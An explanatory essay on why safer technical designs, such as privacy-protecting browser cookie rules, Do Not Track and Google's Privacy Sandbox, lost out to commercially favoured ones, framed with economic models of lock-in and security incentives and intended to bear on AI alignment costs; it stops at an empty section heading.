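# Why safer technical designs lose to commercially favoured ones, and what this means for AI alignment

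## How a better design can lose

Engineers usually have more than one way to build a product, and some ways protect people better than others. A messaging service can encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, or it can keep readable copies on its own computers. A web browser can block third-party cookies, which are small identifiers that outside companies store in the browser to follow people from site to site, or it can allow them. Often the safer design has existed and worked but still failed to become the norm. Economists and computer scientists have been trying to explain this since the 1980s. Their explanations matter for artificial intelligence because AI developers face the same sort of choice. An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and using one can carry an "alignment tax", meaning extra cost,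 lost performance or delay.

A case fits this pattern only if a safer design existed and worked at the time of the choice, but companies or users passed it over for some other reason. Many abandoned safety ideas do not fit, because they were too slow, broke, or were less safe than their inventors thought. Most of the arguments are about what "worked" means. It can mean that a prototype ran in a laboratory, or that an ordinary programmer could build the design and an ordinary customer could use it.

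### Early leads and lock-in

Many products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson noted that credit cards took almost two decades to catch on. Few customers carried cards at first, so shops had little reason to accept them, which in turn gave customers little reason to carry one. Once enough shops and customers had joined, their numbers attracted more of both.

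A network effect can lead to lock-in, where early adoption of one design makes switching to another too costly, even if the other is better. One example is railway gauge, the width between the rails. The English engineer George Stephenson took his gauge from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had gained his experience. More than half of the world's railway routes now use that gauge, although engineers have mostly favoured a wider one, according to the economic historian Douglas Puffert in *Path Dependence*. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but the gauge survives because new track and wagons have to work with those already in use, and because every railway company gains from running trains onto its neighbours' lines.

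W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) reduces the process to a model simple enough to work through by hand. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever of two designs, A or B, is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. In Puffert's numerical example, half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each adoption of a design adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers.

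At first people follow their own taste, and A's lead over B rises and falls as if each choice were decided by a fair coin toss. Once *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a buyer who prefers B values A at 8 + 0.1*a* and B at 10 + 0.1*b*. A is worth more to this buyer when 0.1(*a* − *b*) is more than 2, which means A leads by more than 20 adopters.

| Adopters of A so far | Adopters of B so far | Value of A to a buyer who prefers B | Value of B to the same buyer | Choice |
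|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 80 | 60 | 16 | 16 | either |
| 81 | 60 | 16.1 | 16 | A |
| 200 | 100 | 28 | 20 | A |

Once A is more than 20 ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so B never sells again. The same happens to A if B gets more than 20 ahead. Until then, each sale is like a coin toss, and one design always gets that far ahead eventually (here after about 400 buyers on average). So one design must take the market, and which one depends on who happened to buy early.

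Suppose A has 200 adopters and B has 100 when engineers release a much better version of B, which every buyer values at 15 before counting other users. With B's 100 existing users, the new version is worth 25. A is worth 30 to buyers who already preferred it and 28 to the rest, so everyone still picks A, although all of them would be better off if the whole market moved to B together. Each further sale of A widens its advantage. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article, Arthur (1983) concluded that a small subsidy to the losing design has no effect after lock-in, but a large one can move the whole market to that design and eliminate the winner.

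In a variant of the model, all buyers have the same tastes. Design A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, while design B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every buyer picks A, so B never gets the thirty adoptions after which it would have been the better design. This variant seems the most relevant to safety, because a design can look worse when buyers choose only because nobody has worked on it yet. Nuclear power may be an example. Puffert reports Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor was developed from submarine power plants, that its backers rushed it into civilian use for Cold War reasons, and that accumulated engineering experience then kept it ahead of alternatives that might have been better with equal development.

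### The keyboard dispute

In Arthur's model, buyers cannot wait or bargain, and they do not consider what later buyers will do. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody promotes them. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, and critics targeted them. Most of the debate was about the typewriter keyboard.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) presents the QWERTY keyboard layout as a real example of lock-in. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring type bars rose in quick succession, and the designers of the 1873 layout arranged the letters partly to prevent this. Typing schools then happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing on it repaid the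 cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, looked for evidence that Dvorak's layout was better and found virtually none. The Navy report used poor methods. According to their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), the Navy compared first and last test scores for the typists who learned Dvorak, but compared averages of the first four and last four tests for those who retrained on QWERTY. Averaging the early tests by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had reportedly run the experiment himself. In a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who took extra training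 on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that in any market, if a rival design would be better for everyone, somebody can make money by getting people to switch to it. The design's owner can sell below cost at first and raise the price once users have arrived, and a typewriter maker can train typists on a better keyboard. A worse design should then last only where switching would cost more than it gains, and in that case, they argued, keeping it is efficient. They doubted that anyone had documented a market that kept a worse design when switching would have been profitable.

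Puffert, who defends the lock-in account, accepts that the experiments David relied on were dubious and that retraining the world's typists would not be worth the cost. He puts more weight on an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, draws on studies that the critics themselves cite, in which Dvorak typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster. Kay argues that an advantage of that size should normally win in a competitive market unless something blocks it. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the layouts equal, although a slightly unfair test could also produce a difference of a few percent.

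The better reply is that a company can profit from steering buyers towards B only if it knows early on that B will turn out better, and at that stage nobody knows. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, added that the critics had mistaken his subject. He had meant to show that the order of past events can determine an outcome, and whether that outcome was inefficient was a separate question. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but didn't show that any did so in the years that mattered.

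British coal wagons are a stronger example than QWERTY. Until the middle of the twentieth century, railways hauled coal in very small wagons. Scott's research, as summarised by Puffert, put the saving from larger, railway-owned wagons at about 56 percent of operating costs, with a return to society of about 24 percent. But collieries and traders owned the wagons. The law obliged railways to carry even decrepit ones at set rates or compensate the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott answered that few coal users benefited from those. If Scott's figures are even roughly right, Britain kept a much worse design for decades because replacing it required sacrifices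 from people who would not have gained. Liebowitz and Margolis could still object that changing the law had its own cost, which Scott did not estimate.

So the critics were right to demand proof that the losing design was better. QWERTY is a poor example to rely on, but the dispute over it doesn't refute lock-in itself.

### Harm that buyers cannot see or do not bear

Markets can reward a faster keyboard layout more easily than a safer design. A typist who learns the layout gets the extra speed herself and can check it with a watch. Safety is often hard to check, and it often benefits someone other than the person choosing the design.

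In 1970 the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens when buyers cannot check quality, and Anderson illustrates the argument with numbers. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, even though people would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise. Security software has the same problem. Customers cannot tell a secure program from one whose maker only claims it is secure, so they will not pay extra for security, and a company that spent money making its program secure cannot earn that money back.

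Better-informed buyers would not fix everything, because some of the harm falls on other people. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the decision. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, observed that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed that the operators of the networks the traffic came from should pay for the damage, since they could put pressure on their customers or supply the protection themselves.

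Anderson argued from observations like this that computer security fails at least as much because of bad incentives as because of bad technology, and that trouble is likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. His best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, and they spent less on security but spent it more effectively. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not enough to establish the whole theory, but it does rule out the explanation that American banks had less fraud because they spent more on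 security.

The same reasoning applies to software companies that release products before they are secure. In a market with strong network effects, an early lead may decide which product wins, as in Arthur's model, and a company that spends an extra year on safety risks releasing its product after the market has locked in. Anderson describes the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational. A new platform also has to attract outside programmers, because customers choose platforms for their applications. Strict security makes programmers' work harder, so a platform owner has a reason to leave it out at the start and let users deal with the consequences.

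Anderson thought that independent testing, the seemingly obvious cure for the lemons problem, could easily make things worse. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government tested the products it meant to rely on. Under the Common Criteria, a later international scheme, the seller hires the testing laboratory and can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the Common Criteria and did not find its performance satisfactory in any of them. This is one expert's experience, not a survey, but the incentive he describes is clear.

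### Why privacy cryptography stayed on the shelf

Cryptography allows a closer comparison, because similar mathematics did well in one use and badly in another. *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (Narayanan, 2013) separates cryptography for security from cryptography for privacy. Encrypting a card number during an online purchase is an example of security. The customer, the shop and the bank all want the number kept from thieves, and this kind of encryption became a foundation of online commerce. Privacy cryptography often hides data from the company that runs the service, and that company may have good business reasons to want it.

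In the early 1980s Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptography can solve this problem and, more generally, lets two parties compute any function of their secret inputs while learning nothing except the answer. Researchers have since designed private versions of voting, health records, location services and much else, but very few of these systems came into use. Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2*, describes a private location service whose development he led at Stanford. It alerted two friends when they were near each other and revealed no information about their locations to other users or to the company running the service.

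People usually give two reasons why modest, practical privacy tools fail: nobody wants privacy, and the cryptography is too slow. Narayanan rejects both, calling the first incorrect and the second "both incorrect and irrelevant". He does blame weak demand for the failure of a far more radical hope, held by "cypherpunk" activists, that encryption would undermine governments. But he finds other causes for the failure of the modest tools.

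One reason privacy-protecting tools lose is that customers do not know they are possible. A company that advertised a location service that never learns anyone's location would probably sound less trustworthy as a result. Users also struggle to manage encryption keys, and Narayanan thinks any consumer product that requires them to try is bound to fail. Complexity is a problem for programmers too, and he regards this as perhaps the most underrated cause. Developers can get ordinary security from ready-made components that experts have checked, such as a library for storing passwords. But a private version of a particular service needs its own protocol, and hardly any developers can turn a research paper into correct code. They make mistakes on much easier things too. A 2009 study found that 11 popular web services had a flaw that every cryptography course covers.

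Narayanan considered money a tougher obstacle. Privacy cryptography aims, roughly, to stop companies from reusing personal data for other purposes, and a large part of the digital economy depends on that reuse. He saw regulation as the only force strong enough to change this. He drew on work by Alessandro Acquisti, who found that people make poor privacy choices because they lack information, cannot think through the consequences, and misjudge delayed harms. A sceptic can answer that people who give their data away do not mind very much. Behaviour alone fits either reading, so this is the weakest part of Narayanan's case against the "no demand" explanation.

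He also thinks cryptographers misjudged whom people trust. Their protocols usually assume that users trust their own devices and treat the service provider as the enemy. But the same few companies now supply the device, the software and its automatic updates, so a user who distrusts them can't trust the device either. Most people worry more about stalkers, employers, insurers and nosy neighbours than about Google, and are content to let a big company protect their data from everyone else.

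Narayanan's Stanford system ran and did what its designers promised, but his list makes it harder to say whether that means it "worked". If only a handful of specialists could have built a safe commercial version, a company that declined to build one was not simply putting profit ahead of privacy. Complexity and incentives also reinforce each other, since nobody pays to simplify a tool that threatens their income.

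Later experience shows that defaults, the settings a product has if the user changes nothing, can get round some of these obstacles. *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy*, a 2022 paper by Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park, points out that users still do not understand how encrypted messaging works but use it anyway, because services such as WhatsApp build it in and turn it on by default. The company makes one decision in place of millions of separate ones by users. This helps safety when the company picks the safer setting. When it earns more from the less safe one, each user has to find the alternative and put up with whatever stops working. Even a safe default leaves users dependent on the company. Balsa and colleagues note that WhatsApp controls the app and could switch the encryption off with an update.

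### What to ask about each case

A claim that a safer design lost for commercial reasons first needs evidence that the design worked, and for whom. The keyboard dispute went on for decades because many people had repeated the Navy result without reading the report. The next question is who would have paid for the safer design and who gained from the other one, because a company has little reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, however good the engineering is. The outcome also depends on who set the default, since most users never made a choice, and on what the law and the buyers did. American banks guarded their cash machines well when they had to prove their customers wrong, and Britain got rid of its small coal wagons once the collieries no longer owned them.

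## Third-party cookies and Do Not Track

Third-party cookies have let advertising companies track people across websites since the mid-1990s. Engineers proposed blocking these cookies in 1996, when hardly any company depended on them. The following year, the proposal was adopted by a standards body, an organisation that publishes shared technical rules that are usually voluntary. The two main browser makers did not follow the rule.

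### How a cookie follows a browser

A web server normally handles each page request separately, without linking it to earlier requests from the same visitor. An online shop built this way could not keep track of what was in a customer's basket. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, solved this problem with the cookie, a short piece of text that the server sends along with a page. The browser stores the text and returns it with every later request to the same server. The cookie may contain only a number, which the shop uses to look up the right basket.

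An advertising network can use the same mechanism on sites that it does not own:

1. A reader opens a news site. The page tells her browser to fetch an advertisement from the network's server.
2. Her browser contacts the network automatically. The request normally includes the address of the page she is reading.
3. The network's server has not met this browser before, so it sends back a cookie with the advertisement, containing, say, the number 7341.
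4. The next day she reads about an illness on a health site that uses the same network. Her browser fetches another advertisement and returns the number 7341, together with the address of the health page.
5. The network adds that page to record 7341 and uses the record to decide which advertisements to show her.

The network does not need her name for this, but it can add her name later if she gives it to a site that shares data. The practice became widespread. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2013), testimony to the US Senate on behalf of a digital rights group, cites a Wall Street Journal test in which the 50 most popular websites placed more than 3,000 tracking files on one computer, including 223 from Dictionary.com.

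### The 1997 rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone can take part. In December 1995, its working group on web protocols asked a few members to agree on a standard way for websites to remember visitors. David Kristol of Bell Labs led them, and Montulli joined. They soon settled on Netscape's cookies, which were already widely used, and began turning the company's loose description into a precise specification.

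Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, realized that companies could use third-party cookies to build profiles of people's browsing. He persuaded the others that this would greatly trouble Europeans, at least. The European Union had adopted a directive on personal data in October 1995, and its consent requirement seemed to Kristol to make such cookies illegal there. The group was barely aware that advertising networks existed. DoubleClick, which became a leading one, had incorporated in January 1996 but did not come up in the group's discussions until June.

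The rule was in the group's first public draft, in February 1996. The IETF published the final version a year later as RFC 2109, Kristol and Montulli's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (1997). It required browsers to refuse third-party cookies in "unverifiable" requests, meaning those whose destination the user cannot check beforehand, such as a request for an image that the browser loads automatically. Browser makers could offer a setting that lifted the ban, but it had to be off by default.

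One early warning came in August 1996, when a participant named Paul Grand complained that the rule "hurts web commerce". Harald Alvestrand, a member of the IETF's steering group, replied that he could not see how advertising services would suffer much if they were unable to track users. The steering group wanted stricter wording than the working group did.

The advertising networks noticed the rule only after publication. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick wrote to the working group that the rule was practically a ban, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Hedlund (1997), who had taken the group's minutes, answered that this was exactly the intention, and that DoubleClick had built its business on a loophole. Merriman also suggested that the standard simply explain the risk and let each browser designer decide. Hedlund urged the group to reject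 this, arguing that it meant ignoring the social effects of their own work.

Kristol thought the advertising networks had misdescribed what they stood to lose. Without third-party cookies, a network could still send advertisements and choose them by the subject of the page, so the rule threatened a business model based on tracking, but not advertising itself. Yaron Goland of Microsoft worried about small websites that depended on advertising money. Kristol's distinction doesn't fully resolve this concern, since a site can fail because its advertisements earn less, even if it still has plenty of them.

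### Why the browser makers ignored it

Netscape added a setting that let users refuse third-party cookies, but both Netscape and Microsoft's Internet Explorer left the cookies on by default. Kristol did not find this surprising. Both companies were giving their browsers away to win the market, while selling server software to businesses that ran websites. Those businesses wanted advertising, and most advertising networks wanted to target it. Netscape and Microsoft therefore had more reason to please the businesses that paid them than the users whose privacy was at stake.

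The new standard also had a technical flaw. It added items to the cookie, and the two browsers handled unfamiliar items differently. Netscape's Navigator took the first one as the cookie's name and value, while Internet Explorer took the last. A server that sent the new kind of cookie to Internet Explorer, which then had 20 to 30 percent of the market, could get the wrong information back.

The group eventually solved the problem by putting new cookies in a separate message header, which old browsers would ignore. But then neither websites nor browser makers had much reason to move first, a difficulty credit cards also faced in their early years. A website that adopted the new format would have to send both kinds of cookie for years, at extra cost and with little benefit until most browsers supported the new one. Browser makers had little reason to support a format that few websites used.

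This deadlock is a better explanation for the failure of the new format than for the failure of the privacy rule. A browser can refuse third-party cookies in any format without any change to websites, and Netscape's optional setting already did so. The main obstacle to making refusal the default was commercial.

Delay also hurt the standard. The specification was essentially complete after seven months, but the IETF took another seven to publish it. In those fourteen months, Internet Explorer became a serious competitor and advertising networks became common. A standard published sooner would have met fewer opponents, though Netscape could still have ignored it.

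The working group sought a compromise in "certified cookies", an idea from Dan Jaye, a participant. Each cookie would come with a signed statement of how its sender would use the information, and independent auditors would check that the sender kept to it. Users could tell their browsers which uses to accept. In May 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's other main standards body, started a related project, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Websites would publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, and the browser would compare each policy with the user's wishes. Advertisers became more open to such ideas as the threat of regulation grew. The digital rights group EFF later listed P3P among the failed attempts to protect users from tracking.

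To get the technical repairs agreed, Kristol took the privacy rule out of the draft in October 1997. He put it back the following February, and to his surprise nobody objected. The steering group then held up the document for two years, largely because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy. In October 2000 the IETF published RFC 2965, Kristol and Montulli's revised *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2000), with the rule still in it, and a companion memo discouraging some uses of cookies. The major vendors largely ignored the new standard too. In the standard that replaced it, Barth (2011) acknowledged that cookies have "many historical infelicities that degrade their security and privacy".

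In 1997, people sometimes asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual privacy violation, and he had to say no. A real case emerged in January 2000, when DoubleClick was merging with Abacus Direct, a company with a large marketing database. News reports revealed that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them. According to Brookman, a court dismissed a class action against DoubleClick, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, closed its investigation without alleging that tracking people without their explicit consent broke the law.

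Most users did nothing about cookies. One study of more than a billion page views found that users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies. Kristol pointed out that many users had never heard of cookies, and that those who had could not easily refuse the unwanted ones while keeping the ones that shopping sites needed. The low rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users didn't mind cookies.

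### A request instead of a block

The next serious attempt began in 2007, when ten consumer groups asked the FTC for a "Do Not Track" list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. Advertising companies would report the web addresses they used for tracking, and browsers would block those addresses for anyone who opted in. At first nothing came of it. In July 2009 the researcher Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, an engineer at the Firefox maker Mozilla, tried a simpler approach with an add-on that attached a short message to every web request, asking the recipient not to track the user. In its final form the message was "DNT: 1".

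Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, quotes Soghoian as recalling that Stamm built the first version in only a few minutes. Soghoian saw in 2011 that the difficulty was what advertising networks would do when they received the message, and none had agreed to look for it. Microsoft built a version of the original idea into Internet Explorer 9, which could block every tracker on a list the user had downloaded. But privacy advocates soon united behind the message. Brookman explained it as a compromise that would avoid an arms race, because networks could keep showing untargeted advertisements and collecting the data they needed to operate, and users would not have to block them.

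For a while, Do Not Track seemed to work. The FTC's chairman backed it in July 2010, and the agency formally recommended it that December. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added the setting in 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012. The W3C formed a working group in September 2011 to define the signal and how websites should respond to it. In February 2012, at a White House event, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main American advertising trade associations, promised to make browser signals work as an opt-out within nine months. Fourteen months later, Brookman told the Senate that only a handful of tracking companies responded to the signal in any way.

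### What counts as tracking

The companies and advocates in the W3C group never agreed on what the signal meant. Everyone accepted that some data collection had to continue, since a website cannot deliver a page without knowing the internet address to send it to. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), in which the group's two chairs chose between rival drafts, shows how far apart the sides were.

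The chairs' preferred draft defined tracking as keeping or using data after the page had loaded if the data could be linked to a particular user or device, and then listed permitted uses. The DAA's definition covered only a record of the web addresses someone had visited, so a company could delete the addresses and keep conclusions drawn from them. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with an interest score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could keep updating those scores and using them to target advertisements at people who had switched on Do Not Track, few of whom would have expected this.

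Industry representatives said they needed to keep detailed records to detect fraud and to prove that advertisements had appeared, and one said that accounting law required them to keep records for up to seven years. Other members disputed how much of this was necessary. In June 2012, EFF, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford had proposed an alternative in which a site could place each user in a group of at least 1,024 people with similar interests and aim advertisements at the group, without being able to single anyone out. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up the cookies that identified individual browsers. In July 2013 the chairs rejected the DAA's text as the basis for further work, and later that year the DAA walked out.

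### Whether a default is a choice

By then the two sides had also disagreed about Internet Explorer 10. In May 2012 Microsoft decided that the browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The following month the W3C group agreed that browsers should not do this. Roy Fielding, who had also taken part in the 1995 cookie discussions, changed the Apache web server software to delete the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Trade associations excused their members from obeying that browser's signal, and Yahoo ignored it while honouring the signal from other browsers.

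The industry argued that Do Not Track was supposed to express the user's decision, and that a setting chosen by Microsoft did not. The DAA's 2012 promise had applied to people who knew what the signal did and had deliberately switched it on. Wiley added that websites could not tell who had switched it on. Adding the signal took only 13 lines of code, according to Mozilla, and antivirus programs and even wireless routers could insert it without the user knowing. Mike Zaneis, a lawyer for an advertising trade association, said in July 2013 that 20 to 25 percent of users were already sending the signal and that he expected the share to approach half. The association's members had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, he said, but that was "no longer tenable".

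Some members of the group replied that a company claiming to respect Do Not Track should obey any correctly written signal and not try to guess the user's state of mind. A more basic reply is that someone who has never opened the settings has not chosen to be tracked either, so the absence of a signal can't be taken as consent. Neither Microsoft's default nor the opposite one shows what users want, and somebody has to decide what happens to those who never choose.

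Figures for how many people actively chose to opt out differ widely. Fewer than 2 million Americans, out of more than 300 million, had used the DAA's own opt-out by April 2013. Its supporters said that many people decided against opting out once they understood targeted advertising. Critics answered that the opt-out was confusing, stopped the targeted advertisements but not the tracking, and disappeared whenever users deleted their cookies. Microsoft ended its default in April 2015, yet DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, found in November 2018 that about 23 percent of American adults had Do Not Track enabled. If that figure is roughly right, Do Not Track would probably have reached a share of users that the industry considered untenable even without Microsoft's default.

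The W3C group carried on without the DAA and published two proposed standards in August 2015. EFF supported the technical standard but opposed the compliance standard, because it thought the loopholes would let companies continue wholesale tracking while claiming to respect the signal. Twitter stopped honouring Do Not Track in May 2017. The group closed in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment. Two months later, Apple removed the signal from Safari because trackers could use it for "fingerprinting", or recognising a browser by its combination of settings.

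### Blocking and legal force

Apple had restricted third-party cookies in Safari for years, so the browser had never relied on the Do Not Track signal alone. Brookman told the Senate that Safari users still had the same free websites as everyone else, paid for by untargeted advertisements. This is good evidence that the design worked for users, but weaker evidence of what would happen to publishers if every browser did the same, because those websites also earned money from targeted advertisements shown to people using other browsers.

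Mozilla announced in February 2013 that Firefox would follow Apple in blocking third-party cookies, but Hoyt dates Firefox's protections against them to September 2019. Salehin (2026) reports in *The Third-Party Cookie Phase-Out* that Safari and Firefox both blocked these cookies by default by 2026. Google, which depends on advertising, announced a phase-out for Chrome in 2020 and had abandoned it by April 2025 (Plausible, 2026). Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it had less to lose from blocking the cookies than Google did, or than Netscape and Microsoft did in 1997, when website owners were their paying customers.

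Blocking third-party cookies has limits. In the 1996 discussions, Benjamin Franz warned that if browsers blocked the visible method, websites would share information in ways that were harder to detect. Companies have since turned to fingerprinting and to identifiers hidden in links, and browser makers have had to keep adding defences. A large site can also build a profile from what people do on its own pages. Still, browser makers can block third-party cookies without the advertising industry's agreement, which Do Not Track needed.

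The law can also make companies respond. The European Union requires consent for tracking cookies, and this requirement, unlike Do Not Track, is enforceable. But in the legal study *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) observes that many people click "I agree" on whatever a website shows them, which undermines consent as a protection.

California gave legal force to a browser signal called Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched in 2020. It works technically much like Do Not Track, but Californians have a legal right to stop businesses from selling their personal data, and the state requires businesses to treat the signal as a use of that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring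 the signal, among other things. The signal covers less than the Do Not Track campaigners wanted, since it applies to selling and sharing data and does not stop a business from collecting data for itself.

A legal duty on websites does little for people whose browser has no such setting. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring browser makers to include an easy-to-find one from January 1, 2027, but the law does not require them to switch it on by default.

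## Google's Privacy Sandbox

In August 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let its Chrome browser support targeted advertising without third-party cookies. In January 2020 the company said it would remove those cookies within two years. It postponed the removal repeatedly, abandoned it in 2024, and retired most of the replacement tools in October 2025.

Apple and Mozilla blocked third-party cookies and left advertisers to adapt, but Google wanted to have a replacement ready first. The replacement was meant to protect users better while still letting websites earn money from targeted advertising.

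### Choosing advertisements inside the browser

A browser can choose advertisements and count the purchases that follow without sending a person's browsing history to an advertising network's servers. Academics designed two such systems, Adnostic and Privad, about ten years before Google's announcement. Narayanan helped to design Adnostic. In both systems, software on the user's computer built the interest profile and picked the advertisements, so the network did not need to see the profile.

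Google developed more than 25 browser features for the Sandbox, and 18 of them reached ordinary Chrome users (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, 2026). Its first tool for targeting people by interest was Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which it tested in 2021. Every week, Chrome put each user into a group of people with similar browsing histories and gave websites the group's number. A central server merged any group that was too small to hide its members, but researchers found several ways to defeat this protection. Google dropped FLoC in response to the criticism and designed Topics (Jha and colleagues, *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack*, 2023).

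### One user, two tools

Suppose Ben spends a week reading about hiking, football, cooking, used cars and rock music. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) describes a version of Topics in which Chrome sorts the sites he visits into a list of 469 topics. Google's staff labelled about 50,000 sites, and a machine-learning model inside the browser guesses the topics of the rest. At the end of the week Chrome stores Ben's top five topics on his computer.

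Ben then opens a news site. An advertising company with code on that page asks Chrome for his interests, and Chrome returns up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks. For each week, Chrome has a 95 percent chance of picking one of that week's top five topics, and otherwise picks at random from the whole list. An answer with three topics, such as "hiking, cooking, dogs", has about a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of including at least one random pick, so the company can't be sure that Ben ever read about dogs.

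Other rules limit what the company learns. It gets a real topic only if Ben visited a site about that topic in those three weeks and the company was present on that site. After its first request it learns at most one new topic a week. Google also left sensitive subjects such as religion and politics off the list.

Topics might show that Ben likes hiking, but not that he almost bought a particular tent. Google built Protected Audience to let advertisers reach people who have already looked at a product. When Ben views the tent in an online shop, the shop's advertising company asks Chrome to add him to an "interest group" for it. Chrome stores the group on his computer, along with advertisements for the tent. When Ben goes back to the news site, Chrome runs an auction on his computer among the groups he belongs to. The tent company's bid wins, and Chrome shows its advertisement. Google planned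 to put the advertisement in a sealed frame so that the news site could not find out which one Ben saw.

If Ben buys the tent, Chrome itself matches the purchase to the advertisement, using a third tool called Attribution Reporting. It then sends the advertiser a report, but delays it and adds random errors so that the advertiser cannot easily connect it to Ben.

### How private the tools were

The main worry about Topics was that a person's interests can work as an identifier. If two websites each record a user's topics for several weeks and compare their records, an unusual combination may show that both records belong to the same person.

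Beugin and McDaniel tested this on the browsing histories of 1,207 German volunteers, recorded over five weeks in 2018. They worked out which topics Chrome would have disclosed for each person. Each week, at least 93 percent of the volunteers had a set of top five topics that nobody else in the group shared. About half kept three or more of their five topics from one week to the next. Two websites comparing records had a 2 percent chance of re-identifying a volunteer after one observation, 3 percent after two and 4 percent after three. In earlier work with simulated users, Beugin and McDaniel had found that advertisers could detect at least a quarter of the random topics, partly because some topics rarely occur on real websites.

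Google researchers had already argued in *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) that Topics carries a much lower risk than third-party cookies, which make re-identification certain. The 4 percent figure supports them, and the risk across all Chrome users could be lower still, because interests that are unique among 1,207 people might be shared by thousands of Chrome users. However, the risk rose with each observation, and an average can hide a much higher risk for people with rare and stable interests. Google had tested Topics on private data, so outsiders could not check its results. It did not publish an artificial dataset for such checks until two years after it had switched Topics on for users.

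Advertisers also pushed the design towards less privacy. They complained during trials that topics such as "News" were too general to be worth much. Google then changed Chrome to rank commercially useful topics ahead of those a user had browsed more often. Fewer people share these narrower topics, which makes it easier to recognise a user by them.

Findings on the other tools were mixed. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which researchers found hidden channels in Protected Audience that could leak information about users or give them a lasting identifier. Attribution Reporting did better, as researchers proved that its reports satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a report can reveal about one person.

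Apple, Mozilla and the browser company Brave all declined to adopt Topics. Their browsers already restricted third-party cookies, so Topics would have given advertisers information about people they could no longer easily track. In Chrome, replacing the cookies with Topics would have been a large improvement. But Google never completed the replacement, and most Chrome users had the cookies and the new tools at once.

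### The competition case

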